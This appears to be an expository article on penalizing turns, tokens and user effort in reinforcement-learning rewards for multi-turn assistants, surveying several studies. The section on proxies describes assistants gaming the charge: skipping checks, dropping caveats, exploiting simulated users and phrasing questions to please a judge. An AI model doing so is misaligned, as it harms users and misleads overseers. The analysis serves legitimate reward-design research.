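# Charging for user effort and tokens in the rewards that train multi-turn AI assistants

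## What an efficiency term is and why conversation rewards have one

Developers of AI assistants rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they score a language model's behaviour with a number (the reward) and adjust the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For years they mostly scored single replies. Researchers now also score whole conversations, because a person who wants help with a report or a broken program rarely gets it in one exchange. The reward for a conversation has a success part, which measures whether the user's task got done. Often it also has an efficiency term, which subtracts a penalty for the number of turns (a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply), the user's reading and typing, or the tokens the assistant produced. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

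*From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) builds on PARADISE, a 1997 framework that rated spoken dialogue systems on both task success and dialogue costs. PARADISE rated existing systems, whereas an efficiency term is used in training, so what it counts and what it omits both affect how the assistant behaves afterwards.

### Training on simulated conversations

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe a typical training loop. It begins with an intent, a short statement of what a person wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. They used a language model to extract these intents from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A user simulator, which is a language model playing the user, receives the intent and, in the basic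 version, writes the opening request. The assistant sees only the messages, not the intent. The two models alternate until the simulator ends the conversation or five turns have passed, and 91% of WildChat conversations fit within that limit. Two other models act as judges. They are given the intent and the whole transcript, and each scores the conversation from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores. Training makes the policy (the assistant model, viewed as a rule for choosing the next message) more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring conversations.

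The usual method for that shift is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for training agents. GRPO samples several conversations from the same opening request and calculates how many standard deviations each one's reward is above or below the group average. It then makes messages from above-average conversations more likely and messages from below-average ones less likely.

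The conversation is necessary because the user's full goal is hidden from the assistant. If the first message contained everything, the assistant would have no reason to ask anything and the user would have little reason to write again. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately hide details of the goal. They take software and web-research tasks with precise descriptions, have a language model rewrite each description as a vague request, and give the precise version only to the user simulator. Getting the missing details from the user therefore takes some of the user's effort.

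Training uses simulated users because people are too slow and too expensive. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) used roughly 26,000 conversations to train one assistant on mathematics problems. The cheapest simulator is an ordinary assistant model instructed to role-play a user. The alternative is to train a model on messages that real people wrote, as Suh and colleagues did for one of their simulators. Role-players tend to be clearer and more obliging than people, and this affects results. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a single agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a benchmark where agents use tools while talking with a user. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the user. If simulated users make tasks easier, they probably also reduce the effort and tokens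 a conversation takes, and an efficiency term computed on those conversations penalizes the simulator's effort rather than a person's.

### The general form of the reward

Written out, the reward for a conversation is

reward = success − λ × cost

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much success one unit of cost is worth.

Suppose success is 1 if the user gets what they needed and 0 if not, and cost is the number of tokens, in thousands, that the user reads and types. A user asks for a cover letter. In conversation A, the assistant asks which job the letter is for, then writes a draft that the user accepts after reading and typing 500 tokens in total. In conversation B, the assistant writes a long draft at once, the user corrects it twice, and the user accepts the third version after reading and typing 2,000 tokens in total. Both conversations succeed, but with λ at 0.1, A earns 1 − 0.1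 × 0.5 = 0.95 and B earns 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.80.

When GRPO scores this pair on success alone, both conversations earn 1, which is also the group average, so neither becomes more or less likely. With the charge, A lies 0.71 standard deviations above the average and B 0.71 below (using the sample standard deviation, as Zeng and colleagues do). Setting λ = 0.01 gives the same two figures, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight when every conversation in a group succeeds equally. The charge alone then determines which conversation becomes more likely.

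The size of λ starts to matter when a conversation in the group fails. Suppose the group also includes a conversation C, in which the assistant gives one useless reply and the user leaves after 300 tokens. With λ at 0.1, the scores of A, B and C are about 0.71, 0.43 and −1.14. With λ at 0.01, they are about 0.59, 0.56 and −1.15, so failure is still discouraged but the preference for A over B nearly disappears.

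This arithmetic helps explain how a very small penalty can have a visible effect. Zeng and colleagues multiply a penalty that runs from 0 to 1 by λ = 0.01, so the most laborious conversation loses a hundredth of the reward for a full success. When they trained without the penalty, their assistant showed users between 15% and 61% more tokens, depending on the kind of task, and every writing conversation ran to its six-turn limit. Task scores were also slightly higher without the penalty, but sampling error could easily account for the difference.

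Some rewards penalize inefficiency without explicitly subtracting a penalty. For example, one of the scoring rules tested in *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives progress less credit the later it comes, which in effect penalizes extra turns.

### What a designer can charge for

The countable costs of a conversation fall on two parties: the user, who spends time, and the operator, who pays for the computing.

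| What the designer counts | What it costs the user | What it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Waiting, refocusing, another message to deal with | Another run of the model |
| User typing | Time to compose each message | A little computing, to process the message |
| User reading | Time, depending on how closely the user reads | Nothing directly |
| Visible tokens (text the assistant shows) | Reading time, for which they are the usual stand-in | Computing for every token |
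| Hidden tokens (reasoning, drafts and tool calls the user never reads) | Waiting | Computing for every token |

Imai and colleagues give a rationale for the user's side of this table. They use the user's tokens to measure the effort of putting a request into words, the assistant's visible tokens to measure the effort of taking in the answer, and the number of turns to roughly measure overhead. Hidden tokens don't measure any user effort, because nobody reads them.

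Two designers can both reward efficiency but penalize different things. The assistant that Zeng and colleagues trained writes a draft, predicts how the user would react, and revises up to three times before it shows the user anything. Their efficiency term penalizes turns, user tokens and visible assistant tokens, but not hidden drafts. On mathematics problems, the assistant may generate up to 9,728 tokens in a single round, while the average conversation shows the user 541 in total. This suits a designer who wants to reduce the user's effort. An operator worried about computing costs would want to penalize the drafts as well, but might then get an assistant that revises less and leaves more of the correcting to the user.

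The table leaves out some of the user's effort because no simple count captures it. For example, "Which supplier did you use for the 2019 order?" takes about a dozen tokens to ask and perhaps three to answer, but the user may have to search a filing cabinet for half an hour to find the answer. Simple counts also miss the effort of deciding between options and checking whether a confident answer is right.

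### Why success alone is not enough

Conversation rewards have an efficiency term because a success score is the same for a quick success and a laborious one, as in the cover-letter example. Imai and colleagues found that travel-planning sessions with the same quality rating differed in cost by up to seventyfold.

An assistant trained only to succeed at tasks may not also learn to avoid wasting people's time. Sun and colleagues tested this directly by training an agent on task success alone. On a software task, its success score rose from 38.6 to 56.8, but its score for sparing the user effort hardly changed (43.7 before, 42.5 after), and its score for respecting the user's preferences about how to interact fell from 69.1 to 57.4. On web research, the effort score rose by two points and the preference score fell by more than sixteen. These results cover only one model and two kinds of task,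 with simulated users.

Scoring each reply separately doesn't solve the problem either, because much of the harm from a bad reply comes in later turns. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) examine the common practice of having human raters compare candidate replies to a request. A rater who sees only the next message can hardly judge a clarifying question, since its value depends on what the assistant does with the answer. They suspect that raters therefore favor replies that look complete and presume one reading of an ambiguous request. They propose letting the user answer the question, then judging the assistant's final reply.

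*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), whose training method penalizes tokens across a conversation, shows the effect in a single case. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply supplies finished code that also lowercases the text and removes common words, which the user had not asked for. The other asks what the user wants. A judge of helpfulness preferred the finished code. A pure success score gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher only when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and scored the outcome of the conversation.

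A length penalty on single replies might even make things worse. When each reply is scored alone, a short, incomplete answer gets a small penalty even if it leads to three rounds of correction. A penalty on the whole conversation includes those rounds, which is the main argument for applying the efficiency term at that level.

### The charge is a proxy

Even when a reward covers a whole conversation, the designer penalizes tokens and turns as a proxy for user effort, and uses a test or a judge's score as a proxy for whether the user was well served. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them, with limited resources forcing trade-offs among them all. They prove that if optimization settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.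 If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise an included one, which would increase the objective, so optimization could not yet have settled.

An efficiency term penalizes an assistant for the tokens and turns it uses. The assistant can reduce this penalty with almost no change in measured success by omitting a caveat that no test measures, or by editing a file without first opening it to check it, if the edit usually works anyway.

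The theorem describes optimization that runs to completion. Actual training runs stop much sooner (Zeng and colleagues trained for about 200 updates), and many include an additional penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The theorem therefore indicates the direction in which optimization pushes an assistant, but only experiments can show how far a given assistant will go. Early improvement is weak reassurance, because overall value can rise at first and then fall, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender optimized for two of the four things its designers value.

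The policy can also exploit the simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent trained against a simulator whose replies vary little finds phrasings that draw favourable responses from that particular model, while its real competence at the task declines. An efficiency term could plausibly strengthen the incentive to do this, because a phrasing that gets a quick yes from the simulator also saves turns. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that every component added to a reward gives the policy another thing to exploit.

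The problem with an efficiency term is that the easiest way to lower the count may not be to improve the conversation. An assistant can leave the user to do work that it should have done, skip a check or a question that the task needed, or drop a warning the user would have wanted. In each case, the conversation looks more efficient by the only measure that training used.

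## Charging for each turn

Researchers subtracted reward for each turn long before they trained chatbots on whole conversations. In the 1990s they began using reinforcement learning to train spoken-dialogue systems, which talk with people to help with tasks such as finding a restaurant. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1998 paper by Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert as an early example of a reward that combined task success with dialogue length. A group at Cambridge settled on a simple version that gives 20 points for a successful dialogue and none for a failed one, then subtracts 1 point for every turn. Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, used it for a system that covered about 150 restaurants. They trained one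 policy on simulated callers and another on people hired online, who reported after each call whether it had succeeded. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) uses the same formula for a live telephone line.

The practice continued into the 2020s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) subtracts a constant from the reward for each turn, on the assumption that "shorter dialogue is better". *An Asynchronous Updating Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task-oriented Dialog System* (2023) trains a simulated user alongside the system but penalizes only the system for dialogue length.

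### What one more turn has to earn

If p is the chance of success and N the number of turns, the expected reward is 20p − N. One more exchange lowers the reward by 1 point, so it is worthwhile only if it raises p by more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points. (Dividing everything by 20 gives the general form of the reward with λ = 0.05 per turn.) Suppose a restaurant system estimates an 80% chance that the user said "Thai", and a confirmation would raise that to 96%. The gain is 16 percentage points, so the system should ask. If the estimate is already 92%, confirming would add only 4 percentage points, so the system should go ahead without it.

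In long dialogues, the same formula can score a success below a failure. Gašić and Young allowed up to 30 turns, so a call that finds the caller a restaurant on turn 25 gets a reward of −5, while a call that fails on turn 2 gets −2. If a system would need seven more turns for a 30% chance of success, giving up would have a higher expected reward.

The five-point threshold is also arbitrary. Ultes and colleagues warn that if the success reward is too large, the system doesn't learn to avoid irritating habits such as repeating itself, and if it is too small, the system may offer unsuitable options before finding out what the user needs. They kept the turn charge at 1 and chose a new success reward by hand for each of six search tasks. The new rewards ranged from 14, for restaurants in Cambridge, to 47, for laptops and for restaurants in San Francisco. An extra turn therefore breaks even if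 it raises the chance of success by 7.1 percentage points at the lowest reward, or 2.1 at the highest. With simulated users, success on the laptop task rose from 44.6% to 54.6%, and the average dialogue grew from 7.5 to 8.7 turns. On Cambridge restaurants, the only task where they had lowered the reward, success fell from 88.8% to 86.2% and dialogue length stayed about the same.

The old reward already favored the new laptop policy, which gained 10 points of success for 1.2 extra turns. That is about 8 points per turn, well above the old break-even figure of 5. Scored with the old reward, the new policy averages 2.2 and the old one 1.4. The new policies also score higher on the other four tasks where Ultes and colleagues raised the success reward, though only barely on San Francisco restaurants. Training on 4,000 dialogues with the old reward hadn't been enough to find these better policies.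 The break-even figure describes an ideal policy, but the weight also seems to affect how close a real training run gets to one.

### Discounting as a turn charge

A designer can charge for turns by discounting later rewards instead of subtracting points. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies a reward that arrives i steps later by γ^i, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95 and no flat charge per turn, a success worth 20 points on the first turn is worth 19 on the second and 18.05 on the third. Gašić and Young set γ to 1, which leaves only the flat charge.

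Under discounting, one more exchange increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success from p to more than p/γ. A system with a 90% chance must reach 94.7%, a gain of nearly 5 percentage points, but a system with a 20% chance must reach only 21.1%. Under the flat charge, both must gain 5 percentage points. The discounting penalty for an extra turn also shrinks as the conversation goes on. Moving a success from turn 1 to turn 2 lowers the reward by a full point, while moving it from turn 20 to turn 21 lowers it by about 0.4.

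Discounting and a flat charge differ most in how they treat failed conversations. With discounting, a failure earns zero however long it lasts, so the system gains nothing by cutting a hopeless call short. A success on turn 25 still earns about 5.8 points, which is better than any failure. Discounting therefore suits a designer who wants the system to persist on hard tasks, and a flat charge suits one who thinks a long failure is worse for the user than a short one.

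### When a question is worth its cost

Both charges apply to every turn alike, but the decision that matters most for an assistant is whether to spend a turn on a clarifying question. Decision theory has had a rule for this since the 1960s, based on the value of information. Let U(a) be the expected success of an action a given what the assistant currently believes, and let c be the cost of asking. The assistant should ask only if

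E[max U(a | answer)] − max U(a) > c

The first term is the expected success of the best action after the user answers, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the expected success of the best action now.

Suppose a user wants a table at a restaurant with two branches, and the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user means the downtown one. Booking that branch now succeeds 60% of the time, while booking after a clear answer always succeeds. If success earns a reward of 1, the answer is worth 0.4, so the assistant should ask when each turn deducts 0.05. If the assistant were 97% sure, the answer would be worth 0.03 and it should just book. If the user only wanted to see the menu, and both branches have the same one, the answer would be worth nothing however unsure the assistant was about the branch, and an assistant that asks until it is certain would waste a turn.

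*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that an answer never has negative value before any charge for asking is subtracted, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and act as it had planned. The proof assumes that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best available action, which a language model may well fail to do. Still, the result shows why some charge is necessary, because without one the assistant would never have a reason to stop asking questions.

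The calculation changes when the user can easily fix a mistake. If correcting a wrong booking also carries a penalty of 0.05, booking first gives an average reward of 1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.98, because it needs a correction only 40% of the time. Asking first gives 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Booking first remains better until the penalty for a correction exceeds 0.125, as it might if the restaurant keeps a deposit.

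### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into a system called REVOIR. Before each message, a language model lists several guesses at what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It drafts candidate questions, simulates the user's answer to each one under each guess, and estimates how good the assistant's next action would be given that answer. REVOIR asks the best question only if its value, minus a penalty for asking and answering, is higher than the value of acting immediately. The method needs no training because the assistant does all of this during the conversation.

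One of their two tests was ADAPT, a text simulation of a household in which an assistant prepares breakfast for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR scored 58.8% for people whose preference profiles it had been given as examples and 56.0% for new people, with about 2 questions per task. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions on this benchmark scored 44.1% and 42.9% with nearly 10. The 13–15% improvement that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report is this difference in percentage points. An assistant forced to keep asking questions asked 22 and scored about 51–52%. Some of REVOIR's lead came from the example profiles. Without them it scored 51.5% and 49.5%, still higher than the fine-tuned model.

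The charge can hardly explain why REVOIR asked so few questions. On ADAPT the charge was 0.0005 per question, so a question only had to raise the expected score by 0.05 percentage points to be worth asking. REVOIR presumably stopped because further answers didn't improve the breakfast in its simulations. The fine-tuned model couldn't make that estimate, and it was trained without a charge for questions.

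The other test, CondAmbigQA, consists of ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story filmed several times. The researchers compared conversations that end with the assistant's first answer to conversations in which the simulated user can correct it. With a small Llama model and the most generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when the user couldn't make corrections. When the user could, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. The total of questions and corrections fell at every allowance except the tightest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The other methods tested on this model asked more questions when corrections were possible, though they should ask fewer if a correction can do the same job as a question.

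They also tested ordinary reasoning agents, which decide when to ask, at several levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at any setting above "low", and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. If that's right, charging for each turn would push such a model to ask even less.

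REVOIR saves the user turns by using more of the operator's computing. On the small Llama model, it processed between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation, against 2,600 for a plain agent. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because of what it lets the assistant ask next.

### Dividing by questions

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, deal with a case where looking ahead matters. A simulated robot helps simulated people around the house for several days, and an answer on Monday can save a question on Thursday. To compare methods, they use a ratio called Clarification Utility:

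utility = accuracy / (1 + ask rate)

Accuracy is the share of steps on which the robot helped correctly, and the ask rate is the average number of questions per step.

The ratio amounts to counting each question as an extra step on which the robot achieved nothing. A robot that is right on 80 of 100 steps without asking has a utility of 0.80. If it asks 20 questions, it must be right on more than 96 steps to improve on that, since 96/120 is also 0.80. Each question must therefore add more than 0.8 of a correct step on average. For a robot that is right on 20 of 100 steps, the threshold is 0.2. The table shows how many percentage points one more question must add to the success rate under each kind of charge.

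| Success rate without questions | Flat charge (20 for success, 1 per turn) | Discount factor of 0.95 | Clarification Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.2 | 80 |

Like discounting, the ratio charges a good assistant more per question than a bad one, but its charge is about nineteen times as high. It can therefore favor a method that asks fewer questions over one that helps more. In He and colleagues' experiments, one cautious prompting method had some of the best daily utilities in the later days, although its average accuracy was lower than that of the trained policies.

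He and colleagues didn't train on the ratio. Their main policy earns 1 for correctly staying silent, 1 − c for a necessary question, −c for an unnecessary one and −1 for skipping a necessary one. If q is the probability that the question is necessary, asking earns q − c on average and silence earns 1 − 2q, so asking earns more only when q is above (1 + c)/3. Even when c is zero, the robot should stay silent unless the question has at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary. The reward for correct silence also discourages questions, which a designer who looked only at c would miss. A variant that learns when to defer to the human has a simpler threshold, the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. Both policies often asked many questions early on and fewer as the robot's history with people grew.

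### What a count of turns misses

Turns were a reasonable unit for the old telephone systems. Gašić and Young's system chose among 16 types of action, such as confirming the area of town, and each produced a short utterance. But a language model can put anything into a turn. Asking "Aisle or window?" counts as one turn, and so does asking the user to read a ten-page contract and mark the clauses that matter.

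The easiest way to exploit this is to pack several questions into one message. Suppose five questions would together raise the chance of success by 6 points. Under the 20-to-1 reward, asking them separately takes five turns and is worthwhile only if they raise it by at least 25 points, so the assistant shouldn't ask them all. Asking them in a single message takes one turn and requires a gain of only 5 points, so it should. Once the assistant is sending a message anyway, further questions add no penalty, and an answer never has negative value in the ideal model, so the assistant might as well add every question that could conceivably help. The user then types five answers for a gain of about 1 point each. Some of the questions may also be pointless, because the assistant can't use the first answer to choose the second question. For example, a user planning a party may reply that no children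 are coming and then have to skip "How old are the children?" Bundling can suit some users, such as a person who is about to leave their desk and wants all the questions at once, but counting turns doesn't show whether bundling helped the user or wasted their effort.

He and colleagues count questions instead of messages, so bundling several questions into one message no longer lowers the penalty. Every question still carries the same penalty, which they acknowledge as a limitation. On CondAmbigQA, REVOIR bases the penalty on message length. A message has no penalty up to a set number of words, for example 100 for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice that number. This penalizes a long questionnaire but not short questions asked in separate turns, however many there are and however hard they are to answer.

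An assistant can also avoid asking a clarifying question by answering every version of the request, which takes the fewest possible turns. When asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions, with notes. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than answers from methods that asked questions, partly because the judge didn't penalize length. Most people probably want the full list for a film trivia question, but for a question about medication doses, the user would have to work out which of four answers applies to them.

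Sometimes the user wants a longer conversation. A student working through a proof may want a hint, then a chance to try, then another hint, and people practicing Spanish want to keep talking. If the success score checks only whether the student ended up with a correct proof, a per-turn charge gives a higher reward to a tutor that prints the whole proof than to one that helps the student find it over eight exchanges.

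## Charging for questions by what they demand of the user

Some researchers base the penalty for each question on its content instead of penalizing every question equally. A language model judges how much trouble the question would give the user, or whether the assistant needed to ask it.

PPP, the method Sun and colleagues used to train their software and web-research agent, penalizes questions that the user can't easily answer. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) propose a "user-attention cost", which is higher for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. They use it to compare existing models, not to train them, but it has the form of an efficiency term, so a designer could subtract it from a reward.

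### Three classes of effort

PPP, which stands for productive, proactive and personalized, trains the agent in a simulated environment called UserVille, using the vague requests and hidden precise descriptions mentioned earlier. For software tasks, the vague request averages 11 words and the precise description 194. The agent can ask the user a question at any point while it reads code or searches the web. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano simulates the user, answering each question and sorting it into one of three classes.

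| Class | Where the answer is | What the user does | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | In the precise description | Passes it on | +0.05 for the session, if all its questions are low-effort |
| Medium effort | Outside the description | Thinks, then replies "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High effort | Outside the description, for example in documentation or code | Does extra work to find out | −0.5 per question |

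The full reward adds this amount to scores for task success and for respecting the user's preferences about interaction. Leaving out the preference score, and before Sun and colleagues clip the total to between 0 and 1, if a full success earns 1, then a success after one low-effort question earns 1.05, after one medium-effort question 0.90, and after one high-effort question 0.50. A medium-effort question is therefore worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, and a high-effort one only if it raises it by more than 50. Under the old 20-to-1 dialogue reward, the threshold was 5 percentage points for every question.

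The agent is not penalized for low-effort questions, however many it asks. Only the preference score limits their number, and the simulated users' preferences conflict by design. One type of user objects to any question, while another wants at least three.

Sun and colleagues evaluate the agent with a simpler effort score. A session scores 1 if its most demanding question was low-effort and 0 otherwise. It also scores 0 if the agent gave a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake. This rule penalizes failing to ask, which a plain count of questions can't do. It is easy to satisfy, though, since an agent that asks one easy question and then gives a wrong answer still scores 1. The training penalties, as Sun and colleagues list them, apply only to questions, so a wrong answer given without asking loses the success reward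 but gets no extra effort penalty.

### What the penalties changed

Sun and colleagues picked the coefficients by trial and report a preliminary test of them. They count "good" questions, which presumably means low-effort ones.

| Effort reward in training | Questions per session | Good questions | Other questions | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 90% |
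| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 93% |

The penalties removed nearly all the poor questions but also 70% of the good ones. Some of those may have been superfluous. The test doesn't include task scores, so we can't tell whether the agent lost information it needed. The bonus brought back 0.3 good questions per session and no poor ones, which fits its purpose of encouraging necessary questions.

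Sun and colleagues report task scores for the main training runs, in which they removed one part of the reward at a time. In the software task, the agent must name the functions that a bug fix should change.

| Parts of the reward | Software: task score | Software: effort score | Web research: task score | Web research: effort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 37.6 |
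| Success, effort, preferences | 56.3 | 75.6 | 26.6 | 47.7 |
| Success, preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 23.0 | 44.8 |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 25.5 | 39.6 |

Without the effort part of the reward, the software effort score fell by half, to below where it had started, and the agent asked more medium- and high-effort questions as training went on. With the effort part, questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 per session, and most of the increase was in low-effort ones. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined, while high-effort ones stayed rare. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to ask more questions before it learned to ask better ones.

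Removing the effort part also lowered the task scores, by 2.9 points on software and 3.6 on web research. Sun and colleagues explain that an agent with no incentive to spare the user effort asks many poor questions and neglects the ones that would unblock the task. The last row of the table makes this less convincing, because an agent trained on success alone had no such incentive either, yet it matched the full method on software and came within about a point of it on web research. Perhaps the effort part mainly offsets a side effect of the preference part, which rewards some agents for asking questions that the task doesn't need. The web-research scores also come from only 100 tasks, so differences of this size could be chance.

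There is better evidence that the agent learned when to ask. The share of sessions with at least one question rose from 50% to 100% on vague software requests and from 51% to 85% on vague web-research requests, but stayed low on precise requests. An agent that asked questions merely to collect the bonus would probably have asked them on precise requests too.

### User-attention cost

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, and as assistants that buy products from an online store. They charged only for optional requests, such as a clarification, an unforced confirmation or a suggestion that needs a reply. Exchanges that company policy requires, such as checking the customer's identity, were free. This makes sense for judging an agent's choices, because the agent can't skip those steps, but the customer still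 has to respond to them. With no limit on questions, sessions averaged 2.8 messages that included an optional request and 3.4 that included only required ones.

Each message with an optional request costs

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is a readability score from 0 to 20 and v is a value score from 0 to 10. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, acts as judge and assigns both. For r, it considers whether the message makes clear what the agent needs and why, sticks to one request, avoids jargon, describes any action concretely and is as short as it can be. A high v requires that the answer isn't already in the conversation, that the agent couldn't look it up, that the task depends on it and that the user can supply it. The judge assigns v from the conversation up to the question, without the user's reply, so it rates the decision to ask and not how things turned out. The total is between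 1 and 3 units.

Suppose a customer with only one order asks to exchange the shoes in it. One agent replies, "Just to check, is this about your running shoes?" The judge might give this question 19 for readability and 1 for value, since the customer has already said so. The penalty is 1 + 0.05 + 0.9 = 1.95. Another agent finds that the right size is out of stock in black and asks, "Would you like navy instead, or a refund?" If the judge gives this 17 for readability and 9 for value, the penalty is 1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1.25. The penalty for the needless confirmation is 56% higher, although the customer can answer it with one word.

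Zhang and colleagues use an illustrative penalty weight of 0.03 with a task reward between 0 and 1. At that weight, the confirmation would have to raise the chance of success by about 5.9 percentage points to offset its penalty, and the choice by about 3.8.

A question that doesn't improve the outcome already incurs the basic charge and gains nothing, so a surcharge for low value penalizes the same fault twice. The surcharge makes sense only if a pointless question bothers people more than a useful one that takes the same time to answer. Zhang and colleagues collected some evidence on whether it does.

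The surcharges only partly remove the advantage of packing several questions into one message. A bundled message gets a lower readability score, but this adds at most 1 unit to the charge. The total charge for five valuable questions is at most about 2 units in one message, compared with at least 5 if they are sent separately. In sessions with no question limit, more than half of the chargeable messages contained more than one question.

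### Checking the price against people's judgments

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of transcripts. Both conversations in a pair came from the same model on the same task, and the annotators didn't know the costs, the outcomes or how the agents differed. They judged which conversation seemed more tiring overall, then which had the more burdensome questions, and could answer "same" each time.

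In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions, so counting questions couldn't separate them. Excluding "same" answers, the annotators found the conversation with the higher user-attention cost more tiring 75% of the time (95% interval: 64.5% to 84.9%). Zhang and colleagues then ranked the same pairs by one component of that cost at a time.

| Ranking based on | Agreement on which conversation was more tiring |
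|---|---|
| Full user-attention cost | 75.0% |
| Question value alone | 73.6% |
| Reading effort alone | 57.3% |
| Number of words in the agent's questions | 56.7% |

Chance would give 50% agreement, and question length did barely better. Nearly all of the agreement comes from question value, which supports charging extra for needless questions. A designer who charged by the word would therefore have missed most of what the annotators found tiring, at least in conversations of similar length. Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs in which one conversation was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

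The result for reading effort is harder to interpret. The two conversations in a pair typically differed by 0.10 units in reading effort and 0.70 in value, so the test could hardly have detected an effect of reading effort. Zhang and colleagues had also selected these pairs for a difference of at least half a unit in total cost, which favors the full cost and whichever component contributes most to that difference. The study therefore provides no evidence that the two surcharges should have equal weight. They fixed the equal weights before collecting any judgments and kept them as a simple default.

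In the other 60 pairs, the number of questions differed. The annotators said that the conversation with more questions had the more burdensome ones 90.8% of the time, but they found it more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time, so something else about a conversation evidently tires people too. In all 120 pairs, the annotators were reading someone else's conversation. A reader can easily spot a redundant question, but doesn't have to do the work of answering, such as finding a receipt.

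### Who decides what counts as effort

In both designs a language model rates the questions, and the result depends on which model is used. Sun and colleagues tested their trained agent with five different simulators. Its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but its effort score was 74.9 with GPT-4o as the user, 75.6 with GPT-5-Nano and 89.5 with GPT-5. The simulator also writes the user's replies, so the agent may have asked somewhat different questions each time. Still, changing the simulator moved the effort score by about 15 points, compared with 38 from the effort part of the training.

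Zhang and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly. On 80 pairs of questions for each score, it agreed with annotators 90% of the time on both value and readability, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. When xAI's Grok-4.6 judged the same pairs from the same instructions, it agreed with the annotators 77% of the time on value and about 71% on readability. Part of the difference arose because Zhang and colleagues had developed the instructions with the first judge and chosen many of the pairs by its scores. The first judge, itself an OpenAI model, is also biased toward questions from OpenAI models. Annotators tended to find these questions more readable than those from other companies' models, but the judge favored them more strongly.

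These checks measure how well a judge rates questions that weren't written to score well. Training on the score would be a harder test, because the assistant would learn whatever phrasing the judge rates highly. For instance, it might claim to need an answer that it could have looked up.

People also differ in what they find burdensome. UserVille accounts for this in its preference score by simulating professionals who can answer technical questions and amateurs who can't. But its effort coefficients are the same for everyone, and so is the user-attention cost of a given question in a given conversation.

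### What a judge can know about the user

An effort rating depends on what the user knows, which neither design can measure directly. UserVille uses the precise description as a stand-in and treats any answer in it as one the user has at hand. The earlier question about the supplier for a 2019 order would count as low-effort if the precise description named the supplier, even if a real customer would have to search for a long time to find the name. A question could also count as medium- or high-effort when a real customer knows the answer but the description omits it.

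The user-attention cost relies on the judge's guess. For the online store, the judge scores readability from the message alone. "What is the model number of your old printer?" is short, clear and free of jargon, so it should score well, although the user may have to crawl behind a desk to read the label. The mathematical model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates two costs that the basic charge of 1 combines. Submitting a question has a cost for the interruption, and each answer has a further cost for the person's time. But the time cost is the same for every answer, so the printer question is still charged the same as "Aisle or window?"

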